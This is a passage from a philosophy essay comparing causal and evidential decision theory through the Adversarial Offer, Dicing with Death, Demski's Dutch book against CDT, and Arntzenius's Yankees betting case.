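The two boxes' causal probabilities of containing $3 add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a causal probability of 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he buys it for $1. As soon as he has paid, he updates on his choice and agrees with the seller that the box is worth 75 cents. The ticket buyer's valuation falls in the same way when she sets the switches.

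The same arithmetic appears in a puzzle of Ahmed's called "Dicing with Death", which Lu examines. Death has an appointment with the agent in either Aleppo or Damascus, and he is very good at predicting which city people will choose. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin for her whose result even Death can't predict. The coin would give her an even chance of surviving. But the causal probabilities of surviving in the two cities add up to 1, so in one of them she already has at least an even chance for free. Under CDT she never pays for the coin. (Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death predicts people, and that a causalist may sometimes be entitled to accept the unwelcome advice.)

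| Problem | What the agent picks | Causal probabilities of success add up to | Evidential ones add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 ticket, on the instruction-set hypothesis | One of three pairs of settings | At least 1 | 3/4 |
| Adversarial Offer | One of two boxes | At least 1 | 1/2 |
| Dicing with Death, without the coin | One of two cities | 1 | Nearly 0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer can be exploited even if he has no doubts about what causes what. He is certain that the seller filled the boxes yesterday, so his loss doesn't shrink with his credence in an unlikely causal hypothesis, as the ticket buyer's does. But the case requires someone who can predict him, and a defender of CDT may deny that anyone can.

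Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the prediction can be poor. A seller who guesses at random between the two boxes will be right half the time, and she can profit if she does any better than that. If she is right 51% of the time, she can fill the unpredicted box with any amount between $2 and about $2.04 and still make a profit. They mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people, which by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Cavalcanti said that a company should prefer EDT for programs like this.

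A coin that the seller can't predict would help the buyer, because a box picked by the coin contains $3 at least half the time. But under CDT he never has a reason to prefer the coin, since one of the boxes always looks at least as good as a random pick. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to get an empty box, so under CDT he avoids it and buys as before. The ticket seller needn't watch for a coin, because the goblins bias dice and coins as readily as they bias choices.

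Some defenders may reply that CDT was never meant for such problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining about a test of how a car performs underwater. They don't expect many decision theorists to give it, since the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, where CDT is supposed to do best.

They are more hopeful about changing how the buyer handles his uncertainty. He could consider several sets of probabilities instead of just one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the probabilities that are worst for it, he buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so brings $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

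The ticket buyer could do the same by considering, for each pair of settings, the possibility that the lists never match on that pair. With ε at 0.01, the ticket is then worth 1,200 × 0.99/4 = $297 at worst, so she would refuse it at $300.50. But she would also refuse it at $298, even though buying it at that price would earn her $2 a run on average.

### Paying to avoid the offer

People who disagree about CDT also disagree about what "expected loss" means, so Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a loss that is certain. They add a step to their offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents.

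On Monday, the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. Because that purchase is not his present act, CDT lets him take into account its correlation with the prediction, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays 20 cents to avoid the purchase. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

We can do this to the ticket buyer as well. Suppose she learns on Monday that a seller will offer her the ticket for $300.50 on Tuesday. On Monday, she regards her future choice of settings as she would the roll of a die, so she values the ticket she will buy at $300 and expects to lose 50 cents. If the seller offers to cancel the sale for 40 cents, she will pay. Her small credence in superdeterminism therefore costs her 40 cents for certain, even though no entangled particles are emitted.

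Ahmed argues, as Schwarz reports, that whatever supports the principle about identifiable alternatives also supports a similar principle for *sequences* of choices. The buyer who pays on Monday knows that refusing both offers would have left him better off. He may reply that he didn't have that option on Monday, because he couldn't commit himself to refusing on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he couldn't. They also point out that an agent who followed EDT on Monday would pay the 20 cents too, if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The fault, if there is one, lies in Tuesday's purchase. I don't think the sure loss adds another fault, though it makes this one more vivid.

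A different defence is that an agent's choices are often inconsistent over time, whichever theory she follows. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT will pay to commit herself to taking one box before the predictor has examined her, but will take both if she chooses afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is no objection to CDT, because in between she loses her influence over what the boxes contain. In their own case, the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

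One could change CDT so that the agent follows whatever plan she would have committed herself to at the start. She would then refuse to pay on Monday, but she would still buy a box in the original offer, which involves only one decision. The change also has odd results. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under one version of the rule, she should take one box on Saturday because her peppermint decision came before the examination.

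Some causalists don't think even a sure loss proves that an agent is irrational. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game for two players who reason alike. Opening a box earns a player $60 if a coin has landed heads, but costs *both* players $40 if it has landed tails. Each player can also take a side bet that loses $65 on heads and gains $75 on tails. With a fair coin, opening the box and taking the bet each look profitable under CDT. If each player does both, they each lose $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

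Schwarz is convinced that CDT is right about this game. Each player's loss depends partly on what the other does, and neither can prevent that. The ticket buyer acts alone, so she can't use this excuse.

### Selling the bet back

Abram Demski, who corresponded with Oesterheld, reached a more general conclusion in a post called *Dutch-Booking CDT*, since replaced by a revised version. He argues that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from an agent whenever her causal and evidential expectations differ for an act she might perform. His example is the encounter with Death without the merchant's coin.

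An agent who follows CDT thinks herself equally likely to stay or run, and gives herself an even causal chance of escaping either way. The bookmaker takes two steps:

1. Along with her choice of city, he offers a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. Under CDT it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts.
2. Once she has acted, but before she learns anything else, he offers her 0.5 for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She now expects Death to be waiting for her, so she accepts this as well.

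The payments of 3 cancel out, and she has lost half a unit whether she lives or dies. Even if she sees the second offer coming, she takes the side bet, because the bookmaker will make that offer whether or not she does.

The argument requires each act in question to have a positive probability. If an agent is certain not to perform an act, her credences conditional on it are normally undefined, and a bookmaker collects nothing if it never happens. Demski adds that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the act's probability.

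A commenter objected that the bets may change the decision. Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. It almost never goes right unless a cosmic ray has scrambled its decision, and being hit by a ray costs it another 1,000. The causal value of going right is −10 and the evidential value is −1,010. The bookmaker might try to profit from the difference by offering the agent 12 units if it goes right and no ray has hit it. But this offer makes going right the better option, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the difference between the two values disappears.

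Demski replied with bets too small to affect the agent's choice. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. While deciding, it accepts a tenth of a millionth for promising to pay 2 in the same case. The two payouts cancel, so it loses nine tenths of a millionth. I am not sure that these bets exploit only CDT agents, because an EDT agent that is about to go left also expects to pay nothing on the promise.

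The same difficulty arises with the $1,200 ticket. Suppose that after the agent has set the switches, the seller will pay her $300.10 for a promise to pay $1,200 if the readings agree. He makes this offer whether or not she has bought the ticket. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick each pair of settings, she buys the ticket for $300.50, accepts the later offer, and loses 40 cents whatever the detectors read. But if she has already settled on 1 and 2, the ticket is worth only $300 to her and she declines it. The tickets for the other pairs don't give her a reason to change settings, because she expects to sell them back for less than she paid. So Demski's method works on her only if she is undecided, whereas the 40-cent payment on Monday doesn't depend on her being undecided.

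Another commenter suggested that an agent who follows CDT might treat the fact that it is about to act as new evidence, recalculate, change its mind, and never reach a decision. Demski himself wasn't sure how much weight to give a Dutch book.

### A losing record for EDT

EDT also does badly in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes whatever she sees, so a good predictor will have left her no million. The few people who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million are the ones who get rich. Ahmed thinks they are wrong to leave it, because an agent who can see the contents should compare herself only with people who saw the same thing, and among those people, the ones who take both boxes do better. A one-boxer who says this has to accept, as Lewis did, that richer people are not always more rational.

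Dutch books also threaten both CDT and EDT in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an agent wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be a half or a third. According to *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), an agent who follows CDT is open to a Dutch book whichever answer she accepts. The paper suggests that CDT goes wrong by letting the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible affect her choice. Conitzer published a Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties who follow EDT in 2015.

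Frank Arntzenius devised a case in 2008 in which EDT leads to a long losing record. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary bets on one of the teams:

| | Red Sox win | Yankees win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Red Sox | Win $2 | Lose $1 |
| Bet on the Yankees | Lose $2 | Win $1 |

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox bet loses $1 and the Yankees bet loses $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. Someone who ignores the predictor and always bets on the Yankees, as Arntzenius expects a causalist to do, makes an average of $0.70 a game.

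Ahmed answers that the 90% figure is no longer relevant to Mary's next bet once she has heard the prediction. He compares her to someone deciding whether to see a doctor. Suppose people are ill in 90% of the weeks when they have a check-up and 10% of the weeks when they don't. Those who skip the check-up are better off on average, but someone who has felt faint and dizzy all weekend should still go. Her symptoms put her in a narrower group, for whom the check-up is worth having. The prediction likewise puts Mary's next bet in a narrower group, either bets she knows will win or bets she knows will lose. Bets on the Red Sox pay more in the first group and cost less in the second.

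This justifies each bet, but it doesn't fully explain away her losing record. Mary's case differs from that of the patient, whose symptoms don't depend on whether she sees the doctor, because what Mary hears depends on how she bets. She hears bad news before 90% of the games because she is going to back the Red Sox, and a person who always backed the Yankees would hear good news just as often.

Mary also differs from the ticket buyer in that she loses money only because she has to bet on every game. If she may sit a game out, then under EDT she does so whenever she hears that she would lose. She then bets only on the games that the Red Sox win, and makes an average of 20 cents a game instead of losing 70. The ticket buyer can decline every time, but under CDT she still buys.
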